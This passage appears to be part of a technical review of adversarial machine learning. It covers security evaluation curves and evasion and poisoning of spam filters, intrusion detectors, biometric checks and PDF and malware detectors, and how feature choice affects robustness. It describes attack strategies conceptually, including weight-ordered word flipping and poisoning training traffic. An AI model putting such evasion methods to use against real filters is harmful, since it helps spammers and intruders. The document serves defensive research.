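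The method is meant for use before a classifier goes into service. Biggio and colleagues contrast this proactive approach with the reactive cycle of attack and retraining. They expected simulated attacks to make each round of the cycle last longer, because attackers would need more time and skill to find a weakness that the designer had not already dealt with. The designer would still have to retrain the filter, as Lowd and Meek had recommended, but less often.

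### Describing the attacker

The designer first writes down the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and then works out the strategy that follows from them.

An attacker may aim to violate a system's integrity, by getting spam past a filter, its availability, by making the filter block legitimate mail, or its users' privacy, by using a scanner's outputs to reconstruct a fingerprint. These categories come from a taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues began in 2006 and Huang and colleagues extended in 2011. The taxonomy also distinguishes indiscriminate attacks, such as getting any spam through to anyone, from targeted ones, such as passing as one particular person. The designer then expresses the attacker's goal as a quantity that the attacker tries to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through.

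The attacker may know the training data, the features, the kind of classifier, its trained weights and threshold, or its outputs on test inputs. Some of these make others redundant. For example, a spammer who has the word list, the weights and the threshold learns nothing more from the training data or from sending test emails. Biggio and colleagues advise designers to be realistic about how much of this they can keep secret.

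The attacker's capability covers whether they can alter training data, test data or both, and how many samples of each class they can alter. It also covers which features they can change and by how much. The application determines the limits. Some features depend on each other, so the attacker can't change one alone, and a malicious input has to remain malicious after the changes.

The designer assumes that a rational attacker will choose the strategy that best achieves the goal within these limits. The strategy must specify numerically the proportions of malicious and legitimate samples, the share of each class that the attacker alters, and how the features of the altered samples change.

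### Building data for an attack that has not happened

Those three numbers define a model of the data under attack. Let Y be the label of a sample, X its features, and A a variable that is true if the attacker has altered the sample and false if not. The model is

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A)

For a spam filter, p(Y) gives the proportions of spam and legitimate mail, p(A | Y) gives the share of each that the attacker has altered, and p(X | Y, A) describes what altered and unaltered emails look like. The designer models the training and test data separately, because an attack may affect only one of them.

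Biggio and colleagues keep the stationarity assumption of cross-validation only for the parts of the data distribution that the attack does not change. In an evasion attack on a spam filter, they assume that legitimate emails and unaltered spam follow the same distribution as the collected emails, and that only the altered spam follows a new one. Designers seldom have a formula for the new distribution, so they approximate it with spam emails they have altered themselves.

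For each email in a test set, the designer draws a label from p(Y), draws from p(A | Y) whether the attacker has altered the email, and then picks an email at random, with replacement, from the pool with that label and status. If the designer expects 60% of email to be spam and half of the spam to be disguised, a test set of 10,000 emails will hold about 4,000 legitimate emails, 3,000 unaltered spam emails and 3,000 disguised ones. The designer builds a training set the same way, except that some poisoning attacks require adding the poisoned samples one at a time, because the attacker designs each sample against the classifier as it stands after the previous one.

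The designer then trains the classifier on the training set and measures its performance on the test set, as in an ordinary evaluation. Repeating this for stronger and stronger attacks gives the security evaluation curve.

For an evasion attack, designers can simply alter all the malicious test samples, even if they expect real attackers to alter only some. Legitimate mail stays the same, so the AUC10% for any share a of altered spam is

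(1 − a) × (AUC10% without attack) + a × (AUC10% with all spam altered)

A filter that scores 0.099 without attack and 0.050 with all spam altered would score 0.0892 if spammers altered a fifth of their emails. Scores under poisoning cannot be interpolated this way, because every change to the training data may produce a different classifier.

Biggio and colleagues applied the method to three systems:

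| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint check | Network intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Get any spam through | Pass as one chosen user | Get any intrusion through |
| Attacker's knowledge | Word list, weights and threshold | The user's identity and which traits the system checks | Features and kind of classifier |
| Data the attacker alters | Test data | Test data | Training data |
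| Limit on the attack | Number of words per email | One trait, face or fingerprint | Share of the training data |

### Eight spam filters

In the spam example, the designer has to choose between support vector machines and logistic regression, and between word lists of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, which makes eight candidate filters.

The emails again came from TREC 2007, which holds 75,419 real messages from April to July 2007, about two-thirds of them spam. Biggio and colleagues trained each filter on the first 10,000 emails to arrive and tested it on the next 10,000, since filters in real use also classify email that arrives after their training data. They chose the words for each list by information gain on the training emails.

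The spammer in the simulation has perfect knowledge and alters every spam email in the test set, inserting or obfuscating up to n_max words in each. Biggio and colleagues made these changes directly in the rows of ones and zeros that represent the emails. This method is fast, but it does not test whether a person could still read the altered emails.

As in the five-word example, the spammer flips the usable words (those whose flip lowers the score) one at a time, from largest to smallest absolute weight. No other choice of the same number of words lowers the score further. If the spammer had flipped a usable word i but not a usable word j with a larger absolute weight, undoing i and flipping j instead would lower the score by a further |w_j| − |w_i|.

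If the usable words have absolute weights of 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the budget is two, the spammer takes the first two and lowers the score by 2.1. The next best pair lowers it by only 1.9.

The proof requires every change to count equally towards the budget. If disguising the word with weight 1.2 used up both changes, while the words with weights 0.9 and 0.7 took one each, starting with the heaviest word would lower the score by 1.2. Disguising the other two would lower it by 1.6. The proof also requires that the spammer can change each word independently and that the score is linear. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one change depends on the others, so the spammer has to search for a good combination and may miss the best one.

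The simulated attack is the worst possible one against both support vector machines and logistic regression when they use a linear score. So if one filter withstands the attack better than another, this cannot be because the attack was poorly suited to that filter.

Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly. For a sense of scale, the single filters that Biggio and colleagues trained on the same collection in 2010 had AUC10% values only 0.0001 apart. Dividing an AUC10% by 0.1 gives the average share of spam that a filter catches over the range of thresholds, so the difference is about one spam email in a thousand. If two-thirds of the 20,000 test emails were spam, chance alone gives each filter's share a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, so another sample of email might well have reversed the order.

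The eight filters of 2014 no longer performed alike under attack. Each filter's AUC10% fell as the budget grew, but at very different rates, and reached zero after 30 to 50 changed words. At zero, every spam email gets through, even at a threshold that blocks 10% of legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues found that logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly outperformed the other seven filters at every budget, and they recommended it.

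The filters are almost equally accurate, so the designer can choose the most secure one with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Security evaluation curves help to distinguish a near-tie like this, where the curves start at almost the same height and one stays above the others, from a true trade-off, where the curve that starts higher falls below another at some attack strength. The designer then has to judge whether real attacks will be that strong.

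How large a gap in accuracy is acceptable depends on the system. If a filter misses one more spam email in every thousand, a person who receives 20 a day sees one more every 50 days, while a provider that receives a billion a day lets through a million more each day.

The experiment ranks the candidates but does not show that the winner is secure. A spammer who knows the weights of even the best of the eight filters can defeat it completely with at most 50 changes, and inserting 50 words takes little effort, especially if they are hidden from the reader. Such filters are harder to evade for spammers who know less. In the 2010 experiments, Biggio and colleagues also simulated a spammer who knew which words were good and which were bad, but not how much each one counted. That spammer had to change more than 400 words to do the damage that a fully informed one did with fewer than 20.

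### How much of the result is due to logistic regression

The conclusion of the 2014 experiment applies to only one of the eight filters. That filter beat the other logistic regression filters as well as the support vector machines, so the length of its word list contributed to its success. Later accounts have often simplified this. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that the two methods were equally accurate and that logistic regression was more robust. It also describes the attack as inserting good words, although the simulated spammer could obfuscate bad words too.

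Even when the filters share a word list, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss function, because Biggio and colleagues trained and tuned the two methods differently. They trained the support vector machine with LibSVM, a standard program that solves the full training problem, and used five-fold cross-validation to choose the constant C, which balances training errors against large weights. They trained logistic regression with online gradient descent, which starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them slightly after each email.

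This kind of training can itself spread the weight across words. The first spam email raises the weight of every word it contains by the same amount, whether or not the word is reliable evidence of spam. These words' weights begin to differ only with further training. The final weights therefore depend on how long training lasts and how large each correction is, as well as on the logistic loss. A support vector machine trained in the same way would also weight all the words in the first spam email equally, so some of the advantage of logistic regression may come from the training procedure rather than the loss.

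The choice of C is another possible cause. Cross-validation selected the value that gave the best AUC10% on unaltered email, and another value might have been almost as accurate and harder to evade. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first presented in 2013) provides some evidence against this explanation from a different application, the detection of malicious PDF files. Attackers almost always evaded linear support vector machines with as few as 5 to 10 changes, whatever the value of C. But C may matter more for spam, because the spam filters could spread their weights over up to 20,000 words, while a PDF detector counts a small set of keywords.

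A fair test of the two losses would use the same training procedure for both, search equally hard for good settings, and repeat the comparison on several collections of email. Biggio and colleagues used one collection, split once into training and test emails. That was enough for their aim, which was to show that ordinary evaluation misses differences in security. The differences among the eight filters are real whatever caused them, and a designer who had trained those eight would have been right to choose the winner.

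Later comparisons do not support a general ranking either. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) compared logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks (classifiers that pass the input through layers of simple nonlinear units) on images of handwritten digits, which an attacker could alter to varying degrees. Logistic regression was "quite vulnerable", since it misclassified images in which a person could still recognise the digit. This does not directly contradict the spam result, because an attacker can alter every pixel of an image slightly but can only insert or remove whole words.

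The 2016 experiments also included a test with features that were either present or absent, as in a spam filter, and added naive Bayes to the comparison. Retraining on altered inputs made every classifier substantially more robust. A designer who plans to retrain this way should compare the retrained versions, because retraining may change their ranking.

Comparisons that include nonlinear classifiers are harder to interpret, because a classifier can seem secure when the simulated attack has simply failed to find a way past it. This cannot happen when the simulated attack is provably the worst one. In the PDF experiments, neural networks seemed much more robust than support vector machines, partly because the attack failed in this way. It followed the slope of the classifier's score downhill, and for most malicious files it stopped after a few steps without finding a suitable change. When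 the attack also steered towards examples of legitimate files, it found a way past the networks. The same addition made the attack less successful against the linear support vector machine, because following the slope alone was already the best approach.

### SpamAssassin's hand-set weights

In the 2014 spam example, the designer could have security without losing accuracy. The 2010 SpamAssassin experiments had already shown a case where this was not possible.

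SpamAssassin runs several hundred tests on each email. Some look for typical spam words, some for malformed headers that bulk-mailing programs produce, and some report the output of a built-in text classifier. Each test gives 1 or 0, and the filter blocks the email if the weighted sum of these results exceeds a threshold, so SpamAssassin as a whole is a linear classifier.

Biggio and colleagues compared SpamAssassin's default weights, which its developers had adjusted by hand, with weights learned by logistic regression and a support vector machine. They trained SpamAssassin's text classifier on the first 10,000 emails of TREC 2007, learned the new weights from the next 20,000 and evaluated on the 20,000 after that. About half of SpamAssassin's tests never output 1 for any email, which left 549 tests.

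| Source of the weights | AUC10% without attack | Weight evenness |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin's developers | 0.0974 | 0.601 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0984 | 0.200 |
| Support vector machine | 0.0983 | 0.147 |
| Support vector machine, random subspaces (20 classifiers, 80% of tests) | 0.0982 | 0.207 |
| Support vector machine, random subspaces (20 classifiers, 30% of tests) | 0.0968 | 0.434 |

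On average over the range of thresholds, the default weights missed 2.6% of unaltered spam and logistic regression missed 1.6%. This difference is ten times the difference between the two text filters, and it means that over 50% more spam reaches users' inboxes with the default weights. Under the worst-case attack, the default weights were much more secure than those of either learning algorithm.

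The learned weights were less secure because both algorithms relied heavily on nine tests, all connected to the text classifier, that were far better at recognising spam than the rest. Random subspaces, which average many classifiers trained on random subsets of the tests, reduced this reliance. Some of the averaged filters matched the security of the default weights under strong attacks, and a few exceeded it. The table suggests that spreading the weights more evenly also reduced accuracy, because the support vector machine with the smallest subsets had more even weights than the one with the largest but missed more spam.

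The default weights were less accurate than the learned weights, and they were more secure only against a well-informed spammer. The two were about equally secure against a spammer with partial knowledge of the weights, and the learned weights were more secure against one who knew nothing about their relative size.

This matters because SpamAssassin's default weights are public, while a spammer has to guess or estimate weights that an organisation has learned from its own email. The organisation should arguably compare the default weights under the worst-case attack with its own weights under an attack by a less informed spammer. By that comparison, its own weights would probably be both more accurate and more secure, as long as they stayed secret and the spammer could not approximate them with similar training data.

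The worst-case figures may also exaggerate how weak the learned weights are. The simulated spammer could switch each test on or off separately, but a real spammer might not be able to, because the nine most informative tests depend on the output of the same text classifier.

### A poisoned intrusion detector

The 2014 paper contains another true trade-off, this time under a poisoning attack. A detector watches a web server's traffic for intrusions. It learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when a packet looks different. Because it doesn't learn from examples of intrusions, it can catch new kinds. But operators regularly update it with recent, unlabelled traffic, and an attacker can slip packets into that traffic.

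The detector of Biggio and colleagues describes each packet by 256 numbers, which record how often each possible byte value occurs. A one-class support vector machine, a version that trains on normal examples only, gives a packet x the score

f(x) = α₁ exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + α_n exp(−γ‖x − x_n‖²) − ρ

Here x₁ to x_n are the training packets, and training determines the weights α and the threshold ρ. A packet scores highly if it lies close to training packets with large weights, and the detector raises an alarm when the score is below zero. The kernel parameter γ controls how quickly a training packet's influence fades with distance. For two points whose squared distance is 10, the exponential term is 0.90 if γ is 0.01 but only 0.007 if γ is 0.5. The score is therefore smooth when γ is small and has a narrow peak around each training packet when γ is large.

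The designer has to choose between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.01. Biggio and colleagues trained both detectors on 20,000 packets that a web server received on one day, then tested them on 20,000 packets from the next day and 205 malicious packets from known intrusions.

The simulated attacker wants the detector to learn that the planned intrusions are normal. Sending the intrusions themselves during training would be risky, because another security system might recognise and remove them. But the detector only counts bytes, so the attacker can instead send a malicious packet with its bytes shuffled, which does no harm and has the same 256 numbers as the original. Biggio and colleagues therefore added copies of the test intrusions' feature values to the training data, increasing their share from zero to one half.

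Without poisoning, the detector with γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than the one with γ = 0.01. As the share of poisoned packets grew, its AUC10% dropped suddenly, and at about 1% it was already the lower of the two. The detector with γ = 0.01 performed almost as well as it had without poisoning until more than 30% of the training data was poisoned, and then declined very slowly.

With γ = 0.5, each poisoned packet creates its own peak in the score, and the later intrusion falls exactly on it. With γ = 0.01, the score at any point depends on many packets over a wide area, so the normal traffic outweighs a few unusual packets.

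A share of 1% is about 200 poisoned packets among 20,000 normal ones. An attacker who doesn't know which packets the operator will use for training would have to supply 1% of all traffic. The server in the experiment recorded about 340,000 packets a day, so this would take about 3,400, a small number for anyone who can connect to it. Biggio and colleagues recommend γ = 0.01 unless the designer thinks an attacker couldn't realistically supply more than 1% of the training data.

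That advice seems right for a choice between these two settings. However, the experiment used only two values of γ, to make the point clearly. A value in between might have kept most of the accuracy of one and most of the security of the other, so the results do not establish how much accuracy a designer has to give up.

The AUC10% also doesn't show a weakness that both detectors share. Before training, Biggio and colleagues set a parameter called ν to 0.01, so the trained threshold may reject at most 1% of the training packets. If 30% of those packets are poisoned, the threshold has to accept at least 29 of every 30 poisoned ones, and it will also accept intrusions with the same features. This holds for any value of γ. The AUC10% of the detector with γ = 0.01 stays high because it is calculated over every threshold that flags up to 10% of normal test traffic, regardless of the trained threshold.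 Intrusions still score lower than normal packets, but the operator can only use that difference by resetting the threshold with traffic known to be clean.

### When the simulated attack differs from the real one

Each of these results depends on how well the simulated attack matches what real attackers do. The biometric example illustrates the difficulty. The system checks both a person's face and fingerprint, and people commonly believe that an impostor would have to fake both.

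For each trait, the system computes a likelihood ratio: how much more likely the observed similarity score is for the genuine user than for an impostor. It multiplies the two ratios and accepts the person if the product is high enough. A fingerprint ratio of 10,000 multiplied by a face ratio of 0.01 gives 100, so a very strong match on one trait can make up for a poor match on the other.

Biggio and colleagues tested this with scores from 517 people. Without an attack, the system accepted 0.1% of impostors when set to accept 90% of genuine users. At the same setting, it accepted about 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the user's face and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Against such copies, the combined system was no more secure than one that checks a single trait.

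Biggio and colleagues simulated each fake by replacing the impostor's score for one trait with a genuine user's score, which assumes that the fake is as good as the real face or finger. They acknowledged that this assumption may be too pessimistic. The result shows that the belief is unfounded as a general rule, but the 10% and 70% are not estimates of how often real impostors would succeed.

A simulation can also overestimate a classifier's security if the designer overlooks a kind of attack. In their 2014 chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues describe how spammers in 2006 began putting their messages in attached images, which left little text for filters to analyse. A security evaluation curve based on the number of changed words would not have revealed this weakness, however many word changes it covered. Designers responded with software that extracts text from images,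 and spammers added visual noise to defeat it. Researchers then trained classifiers to recognise spam images by their appearance. Image spam later declined, perhaps partly because of these defences and partly because images took more time to produce and more bandwidth to send.

Biggio and colleagues state two limits of their method. First, it is empirical, so its results hold for the data the designer runs it on. A mathematical analysis could give more general answers, but it would need a complete model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which is very hard to obtain for a real application. Second, the method is not tied to any application, so it offers only general guidance on simulating attacks. The designer of a malware detector, for example, still has to work out which changes to the malware leave it working.

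The method also evaluates only the candidates that the designer supplies. In the spam example, all four word lists were selected using information gain, which does not measure how easily a spammer can disguise or insert a word. Biggio and colleagues suggested that designers choose features both for resistance to manipulation and for how well they separate the classes.

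## 2014 to 2019: how the choice of features changes security

Designers shorten feature lists mainly to save memory and time. An email provider that wants a personal filter for every user has to keep millions of filters in fast memory, and a phone has little memory. Sculley and Cormack (2009), in *Going Mini*, trained spam filters on 2 to 64 features instead of the roughly one million that strong filters then used. Each feature recorded whether an email contained a particular string of four characters.

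The small filters lost less accuracy than one might expect. On the TREC 2007 emails, the best filters with 64 features would have placed about midway among the 36 entries in that year's filtering competition. Some training methods gained most of their accuracy from the first eight features. Filters with all the features did much better on those emails when the training labels were correct. But a filter with few weights has less freedom to fit wrong labels, and when ordinary people supplied the labels and got 4% to 16% of them wrong, several small filters beat a linear support vector machine with all the features on two of the three test collections.

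Sculley and Cormack took this as a sign that large spam filters contain many redundant or irrelevant features. For example, if nearly every spam that contains "free" also contains "offer", a filter can drop "offer" and lose little accuracy on unaltered spam. But the spammer then has one word to disguise instead of two.

### Words the filter does not know

A shorter list also leaves out more of the words that a spammer could substitute. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) studied attackers who replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose, such as "money" with "cash". Attackers can make similar substitutions outside email. For example, a malicious Unix script can copy a file with "cat" instead of "cp".

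Suppose a spammer facing filter B from the five-word example replaces "offer" with "deal". The score falls by 1 if "deal" is not on the list, but stays the same if "deal" is on the list with the same weight as "offer".

Earlier models of evasion missed how easy such a swap is. Lowd and Meek had measured the attacker's cost as

c(x′, x) = a₁|x′₁ − x₁| + a₂|x′₂ − x₂| + … + a_d|x′_d − x_d|

where a_i is the importance of feature i to the attacker. When both words are on the list, replacing "money" with "cash" changes two features, so this formula charges for two changes even though the message means the same. Li and Vorobeychik grouped interchangeable words into equivalence classes and charged less for swaps within a class. In their simulations on emails from the energy company Enron, this made attacks much cheaper, and the larger the classes, the greater the saving.

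They then varied the number of features and measured the error of naive Bayes, neural networks, and support vector machines with linear and nonlinear scores. On the Enron emails they used between 5 and 1,000 words, choosing those whose frequencies differed most between spam and legitimate mail. The error was typically lowest at a moderate number of words without an attack, and tended to be lowest at a larger number under attack. Designers usually drop features to stop a classifier from fitting chance patterns, so a designer who keeps more features because they expect evasion has to accept more of that risk.

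One remedy is to replace each equivalence class with a single feature that is 1 if the email contains any member of the class. Swapping "offer" for "deal" then leaves the feature unchanged. On the Enron emails, this method often beat two existing methods designed for adversarial settings, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. It also works only for substitutes the designer has thought of.

The other remedy treats the problem as a game in which the designer picks the weights first and the spammers respond. It minimises

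α × (loss on legitimate mail) + (1 − α) × (loss on spam as the spammers would rewrite it) + c × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

The last term, called an L1 penalty, pushes weak weights to exactly zero, so training also selects the features. Because solving the problem exactly would mean listing every possible attack, Li and Vorobeychik started with a few, found the best weights against them, computed the spammers' new replies, added those to the list and repeated. They also grouped similar spam emails into 100 clusters to keep the calculation manageable.

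This method had the lowest error in every comparison in the paper, but the simulated spammers in the test used the same kind of search that it had trained against. It also gave more features a non-zero weight when the spammers could send more queries. Because the program could use any number of features, this is good evidence that using few features makes a classifier more vulnerable to this kind of attacker.

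Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*. They argued that spammers make sparse attacks, which change only a few features, because the message still has to read like the original. They found that the best defence was to train with an L1 penalty, which leaves few features in use.

The difference may arise because their simulated attacker randomly chose which features to change, according to Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*. If a classifier uses only 10 of 1,000 features, an attacker who changes 20 at random misses all 10 about 82% of the time. An attacker who knows the weights can alter all 10 with only 10 changes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against informed attackers.

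### Adding security to the selection score

Zhang and colleagues kept the short list but changed how the designer chooses it. Their method, adversarial feature selection, looks for the set of m features that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ)

Here θ is a vector of zeros and ones that marks the selected features, G is the accuracy of a classifier trained on those features when it is not under attack, and S is how hard that classifier is to evade. The trade-off parameter λ sets the weight given to security.

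Five hundred words have too many subsets to test them all, so the method adds or removes one feature at a time. Forward selection starts with an empty set. The program tries adding each remaining word, trains a classifier, estimates its accuracy by cross-validation and attacks it to measure its hardness of evasion. It keeps the word with the best combined score and repeats the process until it has m words. Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes one at a time in the same way. This kind of search is called wrapper selection, and the ordinary version does not include the attacks.

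Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, while hardness might be 4 or 12 words, so the program divides each hardness by the largest in that round. Suppose one candidate word gives an accuracy of 0.97 and a hardness of 2, and another gives 0.96 and 4. The rescaled hardness values are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 1.22 and 1.46, and the program picks the second word. It would pick the first only if λ were below 0.02.

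For the spam test, Zhang and colleagues used forward selection with a linear support vector machine on TREC 2007 emails. They chose from the 500 words with the highest information gain and repeated the experiment five times with 2,500 training and 2,500 test emails. The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words. It either knew the filter perfectly or had only the list of selected words and a substitute filter trained on 500 emails.

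They reported results for sets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. Without an attack, ordinary selection was occasionally slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under attack, adversarial selection always caught significantly more spam at a 1% false positive rate, at both levels of attacker knowledge. It therefore improved security with almost no loss of accuracy. But with the largest budget of 20 word changes, even a spammer with limited knowledge could get past the filter almost every time.

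The starting list may also have limited the method. Those 500 words were chosen by information gain, without regard to security, so many of the substitutes and redundant words had already been removed before adversarial selection began. The most secure filter in Biggio and colleagues' 2014 spam test used 20,000 words.

The PDF test used backward elimination on 114 keyword counts, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. The classifier was a support vector machine with a nonlinear score, so the program had to search for the smallest change that would evade detection. It followed the slope of the score from two starting points, the malicious file and the most similar legitimate file, and kept the evading file closest to the original malicious one. This search can miss the smallest change and so overstate security.

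Zhang and colleagues reported results for sets of 23, 46, 68 and 91 keywords, averaged over ten runs with 500 training and 500 test files. Adversarial selection again did better under attack without a significant loss of accuracy, but the results varied more between runs. Only a few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had perfect knowledge. Against an attacker with limited knowledge, the advantage was significant for the three smaller sets once the attacker could add more than three keywords.

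The method seems to have worked because it favoured keywords that appear more often in malicious files than in legitimate ones. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower the counts of these keywords to make a file look legitimate.

The main drawback of adversarial feature selection is computing time. Choosing 100 of 500 words by forward selection means evaluating 45,050 candidate sets, or 225,250 training runs with five-fold cross-validation, before tuning the classifier's settings. Ordinary wrapper selection needs those runs too, but adversarial selection also simulates attacks on each candidate set. Zhang and colleagues considered the computing time acceptable because designers select features before the filter goes into use. It is a bigger obstacle for a designer who wants to choose new features at every retraining.

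### When fewer features help

Bao and colleagues disputed the idea that feature selection weakens a classifier. They trained logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which discards features during training (embedded selection). A heavier penalty discards more of them. Their main test used 784-pixel images of handwritten sevens and nines, and they also tested a ransomware detector with 232 features and a PDF detector with 114.

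For each input, they searched for the smallest change that would fool the classifier and measured it in three ways. The L1 distance is the total of the changes to all the features, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature. They argued that a given change matters more when a classifier has fewer features, so they divided each distance by the largest possible value for that number of features. For f features with values between 0 and 1, the divisors are f, √f and 1.

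| Distance | Smallest change with 10 pixels instead of 784 | Same change as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | About a third as large | 4 times as large |
| L2 | Somewhat smaller | 7 times as large |
| L∞ | 10 times as large | 10 times as large |

The two L1 figures are inconsistent, because dividing a third of the distance by 10 instead of 784 would give a 26-fold increase. Both calculations still show an increase. By L1 distance, the small classifier is more secure only after the division.

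Bao and colleagues averaged the three normalised distances into one security score and compared it with accuracy. Cutting the images to 10 pixels made the score 5 times as high and lowered accuracy by about 4.5%, while keeping 100 pixels doubled the score and lowered accuracy by about 1.5%. For ransomware, using 10 features made the score 3.5 times as high and lowered accuracy by about 6%, while using 50 doubled the score with very little loss of accuracy. For the PDF detector, using 10 features raised the score by 70% and lowered accuracy by only 0.3%.

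These gains depend heavily on dividing by the number of features, which is hard to justify for spam. For example, if a spammer can evade a 20,000-word filter by changing 20 words and a 10-word filter by changing 2, the normalised L1 distances are 0.001 and 0.2. The small filter appears 200 times as secure, even though evading it takes a tenth as many changes.

To defend the division, Bao and colleagues showed that the statistical difference between altered and ordinary inputs was larger when the classifier used fewer features. This should make attacks easier to detect, but it protects only a system that has a detector. They also cited earlier work in which attacks designed to evade detectors got past most of them.

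The L∞ result needs no division, and it does show a real benefit from dropping features. One explanation is that the effect of extra features depends on how the attacker's budget works. A sparse attack changes a few features a lot, and lowers a linear score by the sum of the largest usable weights. A dense attack changes every feature by up to a small amount ε, and lowers the score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

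as long as each feature has room to move. A small change to each of many features can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

The five-word filters show the difference if their features are pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The table gives the smallest attack on an input that scores 2.5 on each classifier. Dense attacks need a change slightly larger than the figure shown.

| Classifier | Features changed in a sparse attack | Change to every feature in a dense attack |
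|---|---|---|
| Filter A (one weight of 4, four of 0.25) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Filter B (five weights of 1) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Ten weights of 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Filter B plus 20 weak features | 3 | 0.25 |

The 20 weak features are mid-grey pixels, ten with a weight of 0.25 and ten with −0.25, so they cancel out on the original input. They double the total weight that a dense attack can exploit but don't protect against a sparse one. Spreading the same total weight over ten useful features makes a sparse attack twice as hard as on filter B, without making a dense attack easier.

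This explanation fits most of the evidence. Spammers change whole words, and Li and Vorobeychik found that longer lists helped against them. With images, an attacker can slightly alter every pixel, and the classifier with 10 pixels was much harder to fool. The explanation also accounts for the raw L1 result on images, since an attacker limited by the total change does best by concentrating it on the pixels with the most weight. But it doesn't imply that adding any feature helps against sparse attacks. The new feature has to take some of the weight from the strongest ones without becoming a strong feature that the attacker can exploit.

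### Features that an attacker has to keep

The number of features a detector uses can say little about its security, as four detectors of malicious PDF files show. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) attacked them in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real files. EvadeML generates many variants of a malicious file, keeps the most promising and alters them further. It opens each variant in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that the file is still harmful.

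SL2013 and its successor Hidost classify a file by its structure, specifically by which paths lead from the file's root to its objects. PDFRate uses content and metadata, such as the file's size and how many times certain keywords appear. Tong and colleagues tested two versions of an imitation of PDFRate, one that used the numerical values and one that recorded only whether each value was zero.

| Detector | Features | Share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get through |
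|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 (present or absent) | 16% |
| Hidost | 961 (present or absent) | 2% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 135 | 2% |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 135 | 100% |

Hidost merges paths with the same or similar meanings, much like the equivalence classes of Li and Vorobeychik. Its developers intended this to make evasion harder, but Hidost did worse than SL2013 in this test. The two versions of PDFRate used the same 135 features and had nearly the same accuracy on unaltered files, yet EvadeML almost always evaded one and never evaded the other. Tong and colleagues had not expected this. A designer who compared only accuracy, or only the number of features, would have had no reason to prefer the secure version.

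They proposed looking for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the attack. For example, a malicious PDF that runs a script when someone opens it needs the path "/OpenAction/JS", which leads to that script. It may also need "/Pages", because the script can fail without it. The path "/Type" is not essential, so an attacker can change it.

Ordinary feature selection doesn't find conserved features. "/Pages" may appear in malicious and legitimate files alike, so it has little information gain. A missing author name may be a strong sign of malware simply because attackers haven't bothered to fill it in, which they could easily do. Tong and colleagues selected features with a penalty similar to L1, but this did not recover the conserved features or produce a robust classifier. Finding conserved features requires testing which changes leave the malware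 working.

Conserved features are mainly useful for making simulated attacks more realistic. Retraining SL2013 on attacks that could change any feature raised its resistance to EvadeML from 16% to 62%. But many of those simulated attacks would have broken real malware, so the classifier was learning to resist files that no attacker would send. When Tong and colleagues kept the conserved features fixed in the simulated attacks, retraining gave significantly better protection.

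### Features that an attacker can only add

Attackers can often change a feature easily in one direction but not in the other. A malware author can import extra library functions into a program without using them, but to remove a function that the malware needs, the author must find another way to do the same job. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues based a classifier on this asymmetry in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018).

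A classifier f is monotonic if raising any feature can never change its answer from malicious to harmless. In symbols, with f(x) = 1 for malware and 0 otherwise,

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

If a monotonic classifier detects a program and the attacker can only raise the program's feature values, the classifier also detects every altered version, because f(x′) must be at least 1. This holds even if the attacker knows the classifier completely and makes any number of such changes. A linear classifier is monotonic when none of its weights is negative. Filters A and B meet this condition, so adding words to a spam message they detect never gets it past them. Adding a sixth word with a weight of −3 to either filter would make it non-monotonic.

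Incer and colleagues started with 13 categories of features from an earlier malware detector and asked how easily an attacker could change each one. They discarded features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept those that were hard to change or easy to change in only one direction. For example, a digital signature from a trusted company is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so a designer can use its absence as the feature. Eight categories remained, one of them only in part.

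Incer and colleagues trained and tested an ensemble of decision trees under the monotonic constraint, using more than a million programs. The ensemble detected 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, about 13% less than an unrestricted classifier with all the features. This is a true trade-off, and they described the loss as the cost of security. If attacks on the unrestricted classifier always succeeded, the monotonic one would catch more malware once roughly one in seven malicious programs used such an attack.

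The guarantee holds only if attackers cannot make the changes that the designer considers hard. Removing an import takes effort, but a skilled attacker may manage it. Microsoft's explanation of monotonic models, which cites this work, notes that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade one. The guarantee also does not cover the 38% of malware that the classifier misses without any attack, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data.

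### Poisoning the selection

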